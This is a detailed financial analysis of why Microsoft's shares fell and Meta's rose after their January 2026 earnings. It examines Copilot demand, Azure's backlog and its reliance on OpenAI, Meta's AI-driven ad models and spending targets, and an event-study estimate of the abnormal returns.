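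Profit margins give Nadella's argument some support. The division that sells Office had a higher operating margin than Azure's division (60% compared with 42%), and its gross margin rose even as more people used Copilot. But most of the Office division's profit comes from subscriptions that need few GPUs, so the 60% is weak evidence of Copilot's own margin.

Analysts at UBS, led by Keirstead, doubted that Copilot was a good use of the chips. They argued that it wasn't speeding up Microsoft 365's growth. They also said many of their checks with customers did not suggest a strong increase in use, though they planned to repeat the checks in case they had missed an increase. They considered the market for AI models crowded and expensive to compete in, and wrote that Microsoft "needs to 'prove' that these are good investments".

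Microsoft's own figures support the first of these points. Revenue from commercial Microsoft 365 cloud subscriptions grew 14% in constant currency in the December quarter. It had grown 15% in the previous quarter, but one point of that reflected when Microsoft recorded revenue, so the underlying rate was flat. Hood forecast 13% to 14% for the next quarter. Revenue grew faster than the number of seats, which rose 6%, and Microsoft named Copilot as one of two products leading the rise in revenue per user. Copilot was therefore adding some revenue, but not yet enough to raise the growth rate.

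Optimists focused on Copilot's growth rather than its size. Microsoft added a record number of Copilot seats in the quarter, over 160% more than a year earlier. The average user held twice as many conversations with it, and ten times as many people used it daily. In a note titled "A Lot to Like", Jason Ader of the investment bank William Blair emphasized that demand for cloud and AI services still exceeded supply and that the number of customers with more than 35,000 Copilot seats had tripled.

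Microsoft did not give the starting number, and tripling is less impressive if that number was small. The company named eight organizations that had bought more than 35,000 seats each, including NASA, the bank ING and the advertising group Publicis, which bought over 95,000. Together they bought at least 340,000 seats, about 2% of the total. These purchases show that some large employers, though not necessarily most, were willing to buy Copilot for much of their staff. That is stronger evidence of demand than a trial by a few hundred employees, which may never lead to a larger order. UBS's checks and Microsoft's usage figures can both be accurate, since use can grow tenfold from a low base and still be modest.

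Several analysts thought the shares had fallen too far. Dan Romanoff of Morningstar kept the firm's estimate of Microsoft's fair value at $600 a share, well above the closing price of $433.50, and said the results fit Morningstar's long-term view. Bernstein's analysts, led by Mark Moerdler, thought Microsoft had deliberately allocated its chips to help the company in the long term, even though this would hurt the share price that quarter and for the next few. Dan Ives of Wedbush also recommended the stock but lowered the firm's price target to $575. He wrote that investors had wanted less capex and faster revenue from AI but had got the opposite.

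These analysts mostly agreed with UBS that Azure could have grown faster with more chips and that Copilot was still small, but they disagreed about how long investors should wait for Copilot and Microsoft's research to pay off. Okemwa (2026), in *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*, reported in June that a shareholder lawsuit accused Microsoft of misleading investors with overly optimistic claims about Copilot. In late July, Microsoft was still giving chips to Copilot before Azure's customers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*.

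## How much did Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI matter?

In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the work Microsoft had under contract but had not yet delivered. OpenAI was losing money and had promised to spend far more than its revenue could cover, so investors doubted that Microsoft would receive the full amount. That doubt probably explains less than half of the $357 billion fall in Microsoft's market value directly. OpenAI's largest commitment had been public since October, and even losing every OpenAI contract would have cost Microsoft roughly $96 billion in profit, spread over several years. By September 2026, OpenAI was paying Microsoft nearly $9 billion a quarter.

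### What was in the backlog

When a customer signs a three-year, $3 million contract, Microsoft adds $3 million to its backlog, which it reports as commercial remaining performance obligation (RPO). As it delivers the service, it records revenue and subtracts that amount from the backlog. The backlog therefore measures promised sales, and Microsoft has yet to receive most of the cash.

Hood told analysts on Microsoft's January call that the backlog had grown 110% in a year to $625 billion. About 45% of it came from OpenAI, and the rest had grown 28%. The backlog a year earlier was $298 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. These figures are enough to work out where the growth came from:

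- OpenAI's part was 45% of $625 billion, or about $281 billion.
- Everyone else's part was the remaining $344 billion.
- A year earlier, everyone else's part was $344 billion ÷ 1.28, or about $269 billion.
- That leaves about $29 billion for OpenAI a year earlier.

| Backlog | December 2024 | December 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $29 billion | $281 billion | $252 billion |
| All other customers | $269 billion | $344 billion | $75 billion |
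| Total | $298 billion | $625 billion | $327 billion |

OpenAI supplied about three-quarters of the increase, nearly all of it through an October 2025 revision of its partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft received a 27% stake in the reorganized OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to Parameter. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it bid first for OpenAI's computing business.

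Part of the other $75 billion also came from a large AI company. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had agreed in November to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure. Hood named this commitment as one reason for the quarter's new contracts but did not say how much of it was in the backlog. If all of it was, the backlog from customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about 17%, compared with 28% when Anthropic is included.

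Most of the new work was also more than a year away. Microsoft expected to deliver about a quarter of the backlog within 12 months, and that part had grown 39%. The part due later had grown 156% and accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total increase. Investors therefore had to judge whether OpenAI could pay its bills in 2028 or 2030, as well as in 2026.

### Why investors doubted OpenAI

OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing and energy, while its 2025 revenue barely passed $20 billion, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Microsoft’s $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI’s debt, explained*. The commitments were about 70 times that revenue but ran over many years, so OpenAI might pay much of the bill from later sales if it grew fast. It could not do so from current sales. If it spread its $281 billion commitment to Microsoft evenly over six years, it would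 owe Microsoft alone $47 billion a year, more than twice its 2025 revenue.

OpenAI would have to raise the difference from investors. On the evening of Microsoft's results, The Information reported that OpenAI was seeking $60 billion from companies including Nvidia and Amazon. A successful round would help OpenAI pay its bills for a while, but it would also confirm that Microsoft's largest contract depended on investors' willingness to fund OpenAI.

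OpenAI also seemed to be losing its lead. It had declared an internal "code red" in December after Google's Gemini 3 model drew good reviews, Reuters reported. It was also trying to catch up in programming tools with Anthropic's Claude Code, which was earning more than $1 billion a year. If customers moved to these rivals, OpenAI would have less money to pay Microsoft. Anthropic's contract with Azure offset some of that risk, though a general slump in demand for AI would hurt both OpenAI and Anthropic.

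Critics of the industry's finances also objected to "circular" deals, in which an AI company's suppliers are also its investors. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but in effect it has exchanged chips for shares in its customer, and those shares may be worth little if the customer never earns enough to cover its costs. Such deals can be sensible, since a supplier may know better than anyone that its customer is growing. But they make sales a weaker sign of demand, and if the customer fails, the supplier can lose both its investment and future sales.

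Microsoft's largest AI customer was also a company it partly owned and had helped to fund. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* concluded that Microsoft had financed part of its own AI revenue. That part was modest. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of a pledged $13 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. In the year to June 2026 alone, it recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI. Its entire investment over several years would have covered about half of that year's revenue, so most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. Some of those investors were also suppliers, which left Microsoft exposed to circular financing it did not control.

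Investors had recently seen a similar bet go wrong at Oracle, a software company that was borrowing heavily to build data centers for OpenAI. Oracle's shares rose sharply in September 2025, when it reported a very large increase in its own backlog. By late January they had halved, a loss of nearly $463 billion in market value by Roytburg's count. Investors had begun to doubt that anyone would fund the data centers. Several projects had also reportedly slipped to 2028, so Oracle would have to keep paying interest on its debt while it waited longer for the revenue.

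After Oracle's fall, a large backlog from OpenAI looked like a risk as well as a source of future revenue. But Microsoft was less vulnerable than Oracle. Its operations brought in enough cash to pay for all the equipment it bought in the December quarter, so a default by OpenAI would have hurt its profits without threatening its ability to pay its debts.

### What was new in January

Investors had worried about the backlog before. In October, when it stood at $392 billion, an analyst asked Hood how much it depended on a few customers. She replied that it covered "numerous products" and customers of all sizes, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. The article quotes no figure for OpenAI.

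Investors could have made a rough estimate of OpenAI's share before the official figure came out. Adding the $250 billion commitment to the $392 billion gives $642 billion, of which the new commitment alone is 39%. OpenAI's older contracts would push the share above 40%. The official figure of 45% therefore didn't greatly surprise investors who had done this calculation. Others may have seen the scale of the dependence for the first time, and the headlines about it were new.

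On the call, Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies asked Hood how durable OpenAI's 45% of the backlog was and told her, "I think everyone's concerned about the exposure." Hood said she would have thought about the question differently and pointed to the other 55%, or roughly $350 billion, which she described as larger and more diversified than most competitors' backlogs. She called OpenAI "a great partnership" and said Microsoft remained its main large-scale provider of computing, but she did not discuss how OpenAI would pay.

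### Did the contracts protect Microsoft?

Mark Moerdler of Bernstein noted that Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, but the contracts in its backlog lasted an average of two and a half. He asked how investors could be confident that the equipment would earn enough over its whole life. If a customer left after three years, Microsoft would still have half the cost of its chips to recover, and newer chips might have made the old ones less attractive.

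Hood answered that the average was misleading because it mixed different kinds of contracts. Microsoft 365 subscriptions usually run for three years or less, while Azure contracts run longer. Many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and she said the GPU contracts with some of its largest customers covered all of it. She added that margins on such contracts improve over time because equipment becomes cheaper to run as engineers learn to use it better.

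The published figures are consistent with her answer, though they don't prove it. The average had risen from about two years to two and a half in the quarter when OpenAI's commitment arrived. If everyone else's contracts still averaged two years, OpenAI's must have averaged about 3.1 years:

(2.5 − 0.55 × 2) ÷ 0.45 = 3.1

That looks too short for a chip that lasts six years, but it depends on how Microsoft measures duration, which Hood didn't explain. If duration means the average wait until delivery, a contract delivered evenly over six years has a duration of three years, almost exactly the result above. If it means the time until a contract ends, OpenAI's contracts would expire halfway through the chips' lives. Microsoft expected to deliver only a quarter of the backlog in the first year, which suggests the longer contracts, since contracts lasting two and a half years would deliver about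 40% if spread evenly. A slow start while Microsoft built the data centers could also explain the low figure.

Even a six-year contract protects Microsoft only if the customer can pay. Suppose Microsoft buys $10 billion of GPUs for a customer that agrees to pay $3 billion a year for six years. Depreciation costs Microsoft $1.7 billion a year, and electricity and other running costs come to $0.5 billion. After two years, the customer runs out of money. Microsoft loses $12 billion from its backlog and still has $6.7 billion of chips to depreciate. What happens next depends on who else wants them:

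- If another customer pays the same $3 billion a year, Microsoft loses almost nothing.
- If the best offer is $1.5 billion, Microsoft loses about $0.7 billion a year on the chips, where it had expected to earn $0.8 billion.

In January, Azure had more demand than it could serve, so Microsoft could probably have found new customers for OpenAI's chips if OpenAI alone had been in trouble. But OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI weakened generally, and other customers would then want fewer chips too. In her answer, Hood addressed the risk that a customer might leave early but said little about the risk of a general fall in demand.

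Microsoft could also limit its losses by not buying chips for contracts it had yet to deliver. On Microsoft's July call, Moerdler asked Hood how the company would cope if the industry built too many data centers. She replied that GPUs and CPUs were the largest part of the cost and had relatively short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases. She said buildings were a smaller part, and Microsoft could delay many of them. Microsoft does not have this flexibility with chips it has already installed or leases it has already signed.

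### What a default would have cost

Reuters wrote that investors were worried about some $280 billion, all of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog. That is future revenue, which Microsoft would have had to spend heavily to earn. At the Azure division's operating margin of 42% and a tax rate of 19%, $281 billion of revenue would produce about $96 billion of profit, or 27% of the market value Microsoft lost on January 29. The actual profit could well be lower, because a customer as large as OpenAI can negotiate low prices.

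Microsoft would also have lost its stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion in October. Even if OpenAI paid nothing more and its shares became worthless, the lost profit and stake would total $231 billion, well below $357 billion.

The January results did not make such a collapse certain. If investors had raised their estimate of its probability by 20 percentage points, a large change for one evening, the expected loss would have been about $46 billion, or 13% of the fall in Microsoft's market value. The 20-point increase is hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out the cost of idle chips and any business OpenAI might have brought after its current contracts. But the direct loss would have to be several times larger to explain most of the fall.

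OpenAI could have had a larger indirect effect. Investors who had treated Microsoft's record backlog as proof of wide demand for Azure learned that most of the backlog's growth came from one unprofitable customer. That gave them a reason to lower their long-run growth forecasts, and Microsoft's value is very sensitive to those forecasts. Nobody can separate this effect from investors' other worries about Azure, because both led to the same lower forecast.

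### A looser partnership

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Index.vn reported that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, with the payments now capped.

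OpenAI could now offer all its products on any company's cloud. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. The $250 billion commitment remained in place. Microsoft was still OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft couldn't or wouldn't support them.

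Under the new terms, Microsoft lost an advantage over other cloud companies, but its largest customer became a safer one, because OpenAI could sell its models in more places and would have more revenue to pay for Azure. The terms also removed the possibility that Microsoft would sue OpenAI over its $50 billion deal with Amazon. Reuters had reported in January that Amazon was in talks to invest up to that amount in OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore finding the outside money it needed, though again from a supplier.

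Microsoft was meanwhile reducing its reliance on OpenAI's technology. In January, its customers could already choose Anthropic's models for some Copilot features. By July, Nadella was telling analysts that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's products. He said one of the company's own models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost. Microsoft chose that comparison, which covers only simple work. Still, a company with its own models has less to lose if OpenAI falls behind.

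### From promises to payments

The backlog hardly grew in the quarter after January's jump. The figures below come from the January and July calls, Microsoft's April call, and its October results (*FY27 Q1*).

| End of quarter | Backlog | Growth on a year earlier | Growth without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | 28% |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | 26% |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | 25% |
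| September 2026 | $677 billion | 73% | not in the announcement |

Hood said all of the June quarter's $51 billion increase came from customers other than the developers of the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Other businesses were therefore signing large contracts, as she had argued in January.

She did not update the 45% figure on the July call, but the growth rates allow an estimate of OpenAI's share in June. If OpenAI's part of the backlog had stayed at $281 billion, it would have made up 41% of the June total. If OpenAI's part in June 2025 was still about $29 billion, the 25% growth in the backlog from other customers implies that OpenAI's share was about 37%. Either way, the share had fallen since January, though OpenAI was still by far the largest customer in the backlog.

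OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue rose as Microsoft delivered the Azure services OpenAI had ordered. In the year to June, OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion, or about 7% of Microsoft's revenue. In the three months to September, it accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, which was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Both figures include OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as its use of Azure.

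OpenAI was also paying its bills. The amount it owed Microsoft for services already supplied rose from $6 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in those months, so if it wrote nothing off, it must have collected about $8.8 billion. The $7.2 billion equals about 66 days of sales to OpenAI, which is not unusual for a large business customer.

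In January, investors feared that OpenAI would default on its $281 billion contract with Microsoft. It had not done so by the autumn, but most of the spending was still to come. Even at $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would need about seven years to spend the full amount. Microsoft's AI business also remained much less diversified than the company as a whole, because OpenAI accounted for about 70% of its sales in the year to June, according to Newsquawk.

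## Why did investors accept Meta's spending plan?

Meta gave investors two reasons to think it could afford the plan. It forecast first-quarter 2026 revenue about 7% above the consensus, and it expected full-year operating income to exceed 2025's despite the extra costs. AI was already improving its advertising, which brought in 97% of its revenue. But Meta was also spending heavily on general-purpose AI models. It had not yet released the new ones, so investors had much less evidence that this spending would pay off.

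### A forecast above the consensus

Meta forecast revenue of $53.5 billion to $56.5 billion for January to March. Analysts had expected $51.41 billion on average, according to Reuters' *Meta boosts annual capex sharply on superintelligence push, shares surge* (2026). The bottom of Meta's range was $2.1 billion above that figure, and the midpoint was $3.6 billion above. Microsoft's revenue forecast had almost exactly matched analysts' expectations.

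Meta's first-quarter revenue a year earlier was $42.3 billion, according to interactive investor, a British share-dealing service. The analysts' consensus therefore implied growth of between 21% and 22%, down from 24% in the December quarter. Meta's own forecast implied that growth would rise to about 26% to 33%.

Exchange rates accounted for part of the difference. Meta expected them to add four percentage points to growth, up from about one point in the December quarter. Those four points are worth $1.7 billion. Even if no analyst had allowed for currency, the midpoint would have beaten the consensus by $1.9 billion after subtracting that amount. Without the currency effect, growth would be about 26% at the midpoint and about 22% at the bottom of the range, compared with 23% in the December quarter.

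Li, the finance chief, told analysts that demand had stayed strong into January and that advertisers were responding to better-performing ads. She also expected full-year growth to be lower than first-quarter growth, because the currency benefit would fade, later quarters would be compared with stronger quarters a year earlier, and Meta was about to offer European users ads that relied less on personal data.

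John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, which owned Meta's stock, told Reuters that the market would normally have worried about such spending, but Meta had forecast high revenue for the first quarter. Strong past growth had not reassured investors in October, when the shares fell 8% in extended trading after Meta reported 26% revenue growth and warned of "notably larger" capital spending (Reuters, *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year*, 2025).

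Before the results, Meta's shares were also cheaper than Microsoft's, at 22.2 times the earnings analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with 27.1 times for Microsoft. That gave Meta more room to surprise investors, though the lower valuation probably reflected existing doubts about its spending.

### How computing power becomes advertising revenue

Meta sells advertising space through automated auctions. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the system compares ads each time someone opens either app. It considers the likelihood that the person will respond and the quality of the ad as well as the advertiser's bid, so the highest bidder does not always win.

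Suppose a bookshop will pay Meta $10 for each sale and a shoe shop will pay $15. Meta's model predicts that a particular user has a 2% chance of buying the book and a 1% chance of buying the shoes. Leaving ad quality aside, the bookshop's ad is worth 20 cents to Meta ($10 × 0.02) and the shoe shop's is worth 15 cents, so Meta shows the bookshop's ad. If the model is wrong and the true chance of selling the book is only 1%, Meta earns 10 cents on average instead of 15. A more accurate model makes fewer such mistakes, so Meta earns more without showing more ads.

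Computing power improves these predictions in several steps:

1. Meta trains a very large model on users' past activity and the content of ads. Meta (2025) calls it GEM, short for Generative Ads Recommendation Model, and trains it on thousands of GPUs.
2. GEM's predictions help to train hundreds of smaller models. In one method, called knowledge distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the large model's predictions. Meta first corrects those predictions with recent data, because people's behavior may have changed since it trained GEM.
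3. The smaller models choose ads while people use the apps. The system has to sort through thousands of ads within milliseconds, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026). Li said GEM itself would cost too much to run for this.
4. Better choices lead to more clicks and more conversions, which are purchases, sign-ups or other actions that the advertiser wants.
5. Advertisers get more for their money, so they can afford to bid more and spend more.

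If advertisers keep their budgets fixed, they get more sales for the same money and Meta's revenue doesn't change. But they compete for the same ad space, and a shop that earns more from each ad can outbid one that doesn't, so some of the gain goes to Meta.

Meta uses similar models to choose the posts and videos people see between the ads. If people stay longer, Meta can show them more ads. Time spent watching Reels, Instagram's short videos, rose more than 30% in the US in a year, and Li attributed part of the increase in use to better recommendations.

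In the December quarter, Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier and charged 6% more for each one. Together, these increases would raise advertising revenue by about 25% (1.18 × 1.06 = 1.25), close to the reported 24%. About three-quarters of the growth came from showing more ads, mainly because Meta had more users and they used its apps more. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the higher price mostly reflected demand from advertisers whose ads were performing better.

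### Meta's evidence for its ad models

On the January call, Li said Meta had doubled the number of GPUs it used to train GEM during the quarter. She also gave results for several improvements to the ad models. The first row of the table comes from Meta's earlier description of GEM.

| Change | Improvement reported by Meta |
|---|---|
| GEM's launch, second quarter of 2025 | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook's main feed |
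| More GPUs for GEM and a new model of user behavior, fourth quarter | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook, over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
| New small model for choosing Instagram ads, fourth quarter | 3% higher conversion rates |

Meta sold $196.2 billion of advertising in 2025, so even a 1% improvement across all of it would be worth about $2 billion a year if advertisers raised their spending to match. Each of the gains in the table applied to only part of the business, so nobody outside Meta can add them up.

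Training GEM seems to cost much less than that. It ran on "several thousand" GPUs as of August, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). If Meta used 9,000 GPUs at an assumed $50,000 each, including a share of the servers and networks, the equipment would cost $450 million, less than 0.5% of the capex Meta planned for 2026. Running the smaller models for billions of people takes much more equipment, but Meta has not published how much.

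All these results come from Meta, which had an interest in making its spending look productive. It didn't explain how it measured the gains, how uncertain they were or what they cost. More clicks also don't necessarily lead to more sales.

Research papers offer some support. *LLaTTE* (2026), by researchers at Meta, reported 4.3% more conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels from one large model of user behavior. It also found that the accuracy of ad models, like that of language models, improves with size and computing power according to a power law, which means that each doubling of computing power removes about the same percentage of the remaining error. If that were 3%, ten doublings would remove about 26% of the error but require 1,024 times as much computing power. Meta could therefore expect further gains, but each would require more computing power than the last unless its engineers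 found more efficient designs.

Passing what a large ad model has learned to smaller ones evidently works outside Meta too. *LFM4Ads* (2025) describes the method's use on Weixin, a Chinese messaging app, where it raised the value of goods sold by 1.17% in one part of the app and 1.35% in another. These gains are smaller than most of Meta's, and they measure sales rather than clicks or conversions.

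Analysts asked Li how much more revenue additional computing would bring. She said she didn't have "an extremely precise answer", but expected the large models to benefit from more computing. When Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked about diminishing returns, she replied that Meta had ranked its 2025 projects by expected return and that they had generally paid off. Meta had funded a similar set for 2026. Investors had good evidence that some extra computing had been profitable, but they couldn't tell how much more Meta could add before the returns fell.

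### What the operating income promise implied

Meta expected total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion in 2026. Analysts had expected $151 billion, according to Molla's *Meta rises after sales, earnings beat and Q1 revenue guidance exceeds expectations*. If revenue matched analysts' forecasts, expenses at the midpoint of Meta's range would leave operating income $14.5 billion lower than they had forecast.

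Meta limited that worry by saying that it expected 2026 operating income to exceed the $83.3 billion it earned in 2025. Adding the forecast expenses to that figure gives the least revenue Meta must have been expecting:

| | Lowest expenses | Highest expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses in 2026 | $162 billion | $169 billion |
| Operating income to exceed | $83.3 billion | $83.3 billion |
| Revenue needed | $245.3 billion | $252.3 billion |
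| Growth from 2025's $201 billion | 22% | about 25% |

The promise therefore implied a revenue forecast for the year, which Meta did not otherwise give. The target looked achievable because, if first-quarter revenue came in at the $55 billion midpoint, Meta could reach it even if growth slowed to between 20% and 24% over the rest of the year. By August, analysts expected revenue of $253.9 billion for the year, according to S&P Global (2026).

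The promise also helped investors limit their estimate of how far profit might fall. Without it, they might have feared that revenue would grow only 15%, to $231 billion, while expenses reached $169 billion. Operating income would then fall by a quarter, to $62 billion. To keep its promise in that case, Meta would have had to cut expenses by $21 billion. That would be difficult in the middle of a year, since a company can't cancel depreciation on equipment it has already installed. But managers who had seen January's sales and the year's spending plans evidently thought such a cut wouldn't be necessary.

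Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked how firmly Meta would hold to its target of higher operating income in 2026 than in 2025 if the economy weakened or AI needed more money. Li said Meta expected to meet the target under its current plans, but she did not guarantee it. She also corrected his suggestion that operating income would grow faster than in 2025, when it rose 20%. Meta had forecast only a higher dollar amount, so any increase would meet the target.

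Meta could also meet the target with a much lower operating margin. Operating income of $83.3 billion on the revenue in the table would be a margin of 33% to 34%, down from 41% in 2025. After the results, analysts expected 2026 revenue of $250.7 billion, which would leave about $85 billion of operating income if expenses were at the middle of Meta's range. Investors who bought the shares on that basis were accepting almost no growth in operating income in 2026 in the hope of more growth later.

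The target also covered only one year and only part of the cost. If Meta installed a server in July 2026 and depreciated it over 5.5 years, just 9% of the price would count against that year's profit.

A legal settlement put the target out of reach. Meta had warned in January that trials over young people's use of social media could lead to a material loss, and in the third quarter it recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US states, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The forecasts and nine-month results in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, imply operating income of about $76 billion to $83 billion for the year. Without the settlement, Meta would be on course to meet the target.

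### Using computing power and selling it

Azure makes money by renting out its chips, so it needs more of them to grow much faster. Meta uses its computing power to improve its existing advertising business. Once trained, a better model can raise the value of billions of ads, so the gain depends more on the size of that business than on the number of chips used for training.

Like Microsoft, Meta was short of computing capacity in January. Li expected the shortage to last through much of 2026 but said the company had done a good job of limiting the effect on its business, and its revenue forecast made that claim credible. Meta also had millions of advertisers, while Azure's future sales seemed to depend on OpenAI, a single unprofitable customer.

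Meta faced a different risk because it owned computing power for its own use and had no cloud customers in January. A cloud company that builds too much can lower its prices and look for more customers, but any capacity that Meta's apps, ads and researchers didn't need would earn nothing. Molla noted that investors had examined Meta's capex more closely than its rivals' because they had cloud revenue to offset their AI spending.

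This risk was not immediate. Meta was still renting capacity from Google and from CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that specialize in AI computing. When Justin Post of Bank of America asked about opportunities beyond advertising, including selling access to AI models, Zuckerberg said ads would be by far the most important source of growth for the next couple of years.

He was more open to the idea later, saying at Meta's annual shareholders' meeting that a cloud business was "definitely on the table" if the company built too much, according to TechRadar's *Meta cloud computing business definitely on the table*. Around the start of July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing one, and the shares jumped more than 7%, as Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune. CoreWeave fell almost 14% and Nebius 17%, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026). Investors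 evidently valued a second use for Meta's data centers, which suggests that the lack of one had been holding down the share price.

### Reasons for doubt

Meta's costs were already growing at a faster rate than its sales. In the December quarter, revenue rose $11.5 billion from a year earlier, but expenses rose $10.1 billion, equal to 88% of that gain. The operating margin fell from 48% to 41%.

The 40% rise in expenses overstates the underlying trend because administrative costs were unusually low a year earlier. They were $0.8 billion then, after Meta reversed some earlier legal charges, and $3.7 billion in the latest quarter. All other expenses rose by 30%, still faster than revenue. Research and development accounted for about half of the total increase, as Meta hired expensive AI specialists and paid for more computing.

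Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, lost $6 billion in the quarter and $19.2 billion in the year. Meta expected a similar loss in 2026. Investors therefore had a recent example of Zuckerberg spending heavily for years on a technology that had not yet made a profit.

Meta had also stopped buying back its own shares, which companies do so that each remaining share represents a larger part of the company. It spent $26 billion on buybacks in 2025, but none of it in the last three months. Li said the company's first priority for its money was to become a leader in AI.

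Meta's debt doubled during 2025, from $28.8 billion to $58.7 billion. Its cash and securities exceeded its debt by $49 billion at the start of the year but by only $23 billion at the end. Meta was still in a strong position, since its debt equaled less than nine months of operating income, but it had less to fall back on if its AI plans took longer than expected. Before the results, Deutsche Bank had warned that fears about earnings and "reduced financial flexibility" could outweigh optimism about faster growth.

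### Better ads and frontier models

Meta was paying for AI that improves ads and recommendations, and for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which compete with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the frontier models, was about six months old. Zuckerberg had put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, in charge of it after Meta fell behind its rivals in 2025, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026).

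Zuckerberg had little to show investors from the new division, which had yet to release its first models. He warned them that his answers might be "somewhat unfulfilling" for that reason. He expected the models, due over the coming months, to be good, but thought they would mainly show how fast Meta was improving. He suggested that Meta could eventually earn money from subscriptions, shopping tools and ads in its AI assistant, without saying how much or when. He also argued that Meta needed its own frontier model because rivals might not always let other companies use theirs.

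The advertising gains are evidence only for the first kind of spending. GEM can raise Instagram's conversion rate without making Meta any better at building an assistant that people will pay for. Belton similarly told Reuters that Meta's returns were "enormous" but came from its core business rather than from generative AI, which produces text, images and video.

Meta did not publish how it divided its capex between the two, but it attributed the 2026 increase to both, naming Meta Superintelligence Labs first. A rough calculation shows why investors could tolerate the uncertainty for a year. The midpoint of the capex forecast was $53 billion above 2025's figure. If half of that increase, $26.5 billion, went to equipment for frontier models and earned nothing, depreciation over 5.5 years would cost Meta $4.8 billion a year, or 6% of its 2025 operating income. The advertising business could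 absorb that loss. But if Meta spent the same amount every year and it never earned anything, the annual cost would pass $25 billion by the sixth year, before counting researchers' pay and electricity.

The two kinds of spending also overlap. Zuckerberg planned to combine language models with the systems that choose posts and ads, so a better frontier model might eventually help to sell advertising. If its frontier models disappointed, Meta could also move some GPUs to those systems, though it would have to adapt its software because methods designed for language models don't work as well for ads. Even after Meta doubled GEM's efficiency, training the model used only 20% to 25% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity.

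## How much of the price moves did AI spending cause?

Nobody can calculate exactly how much AI spending moved either stock, because both companies reported their spending alongside dozens of other figures. Comparing the stocks with the rest of the market gives a narrower range. A sell-off in software shares the same day probably caused three to four and a half percentage points of Microsoft's 10% fall, and a weak Windows forecast probably caused less than one point. Most of the rest must have come from news about Microsoft's AI business, including its capital spending. The wider market contributed nothing to Meta's 10.4% gain.

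### Removing the market's move

Share prices often rise and fall together on news that affects every company, such as a change in interest rates. Economists use a method called an event study to separate these general moves from a stock's response to its own news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the quantity they measure:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

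A return is the percentage gain or loss on a share. The expected return is what the share would probably have earned without the news. Researchers usually estimate it from the stock's behavior over an earlier period, such as the previous 120 trading days:

expected return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) measures how strongly a stock moves with the market, and alpha (α) is its average daily return when the market is flat. If a stock has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero, its expected return is −1.2% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the stock falls 5% that day, its abnormal return is the difference, −3.8%.

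A simpler version sets alpha to zero and beta to one, so the expected return equals the benchmark's return. MacKinlay advises using it only when necessary because it can bias the result. With the S&P 500 as the benchmark, the risk of bias is small on January 29 because the index hardly moved. Even a beta of two would have changed the expected return only from −0.1% to −0.3%.

The table applies the simpler version to the closing figures in *Stock Market Update*. IGV is a fund that holds shares in many US software companies.

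| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Microsoft's abnormal return | Meta's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.1% | −9.9% | +10.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.7% | −9.3% | +11.1% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −1.9% | −8.1% | not in the sector |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | +2.9% | not in the sector | +7.5% |
| IGV software fund | −4.9% | −5.1% | not in the fund |

The broad market explains almost none of either company's share-price move, but other software shares fell about half as much as Microsoft's. The choice of benchmark therefore matters far more for Microsoft than for Meta.

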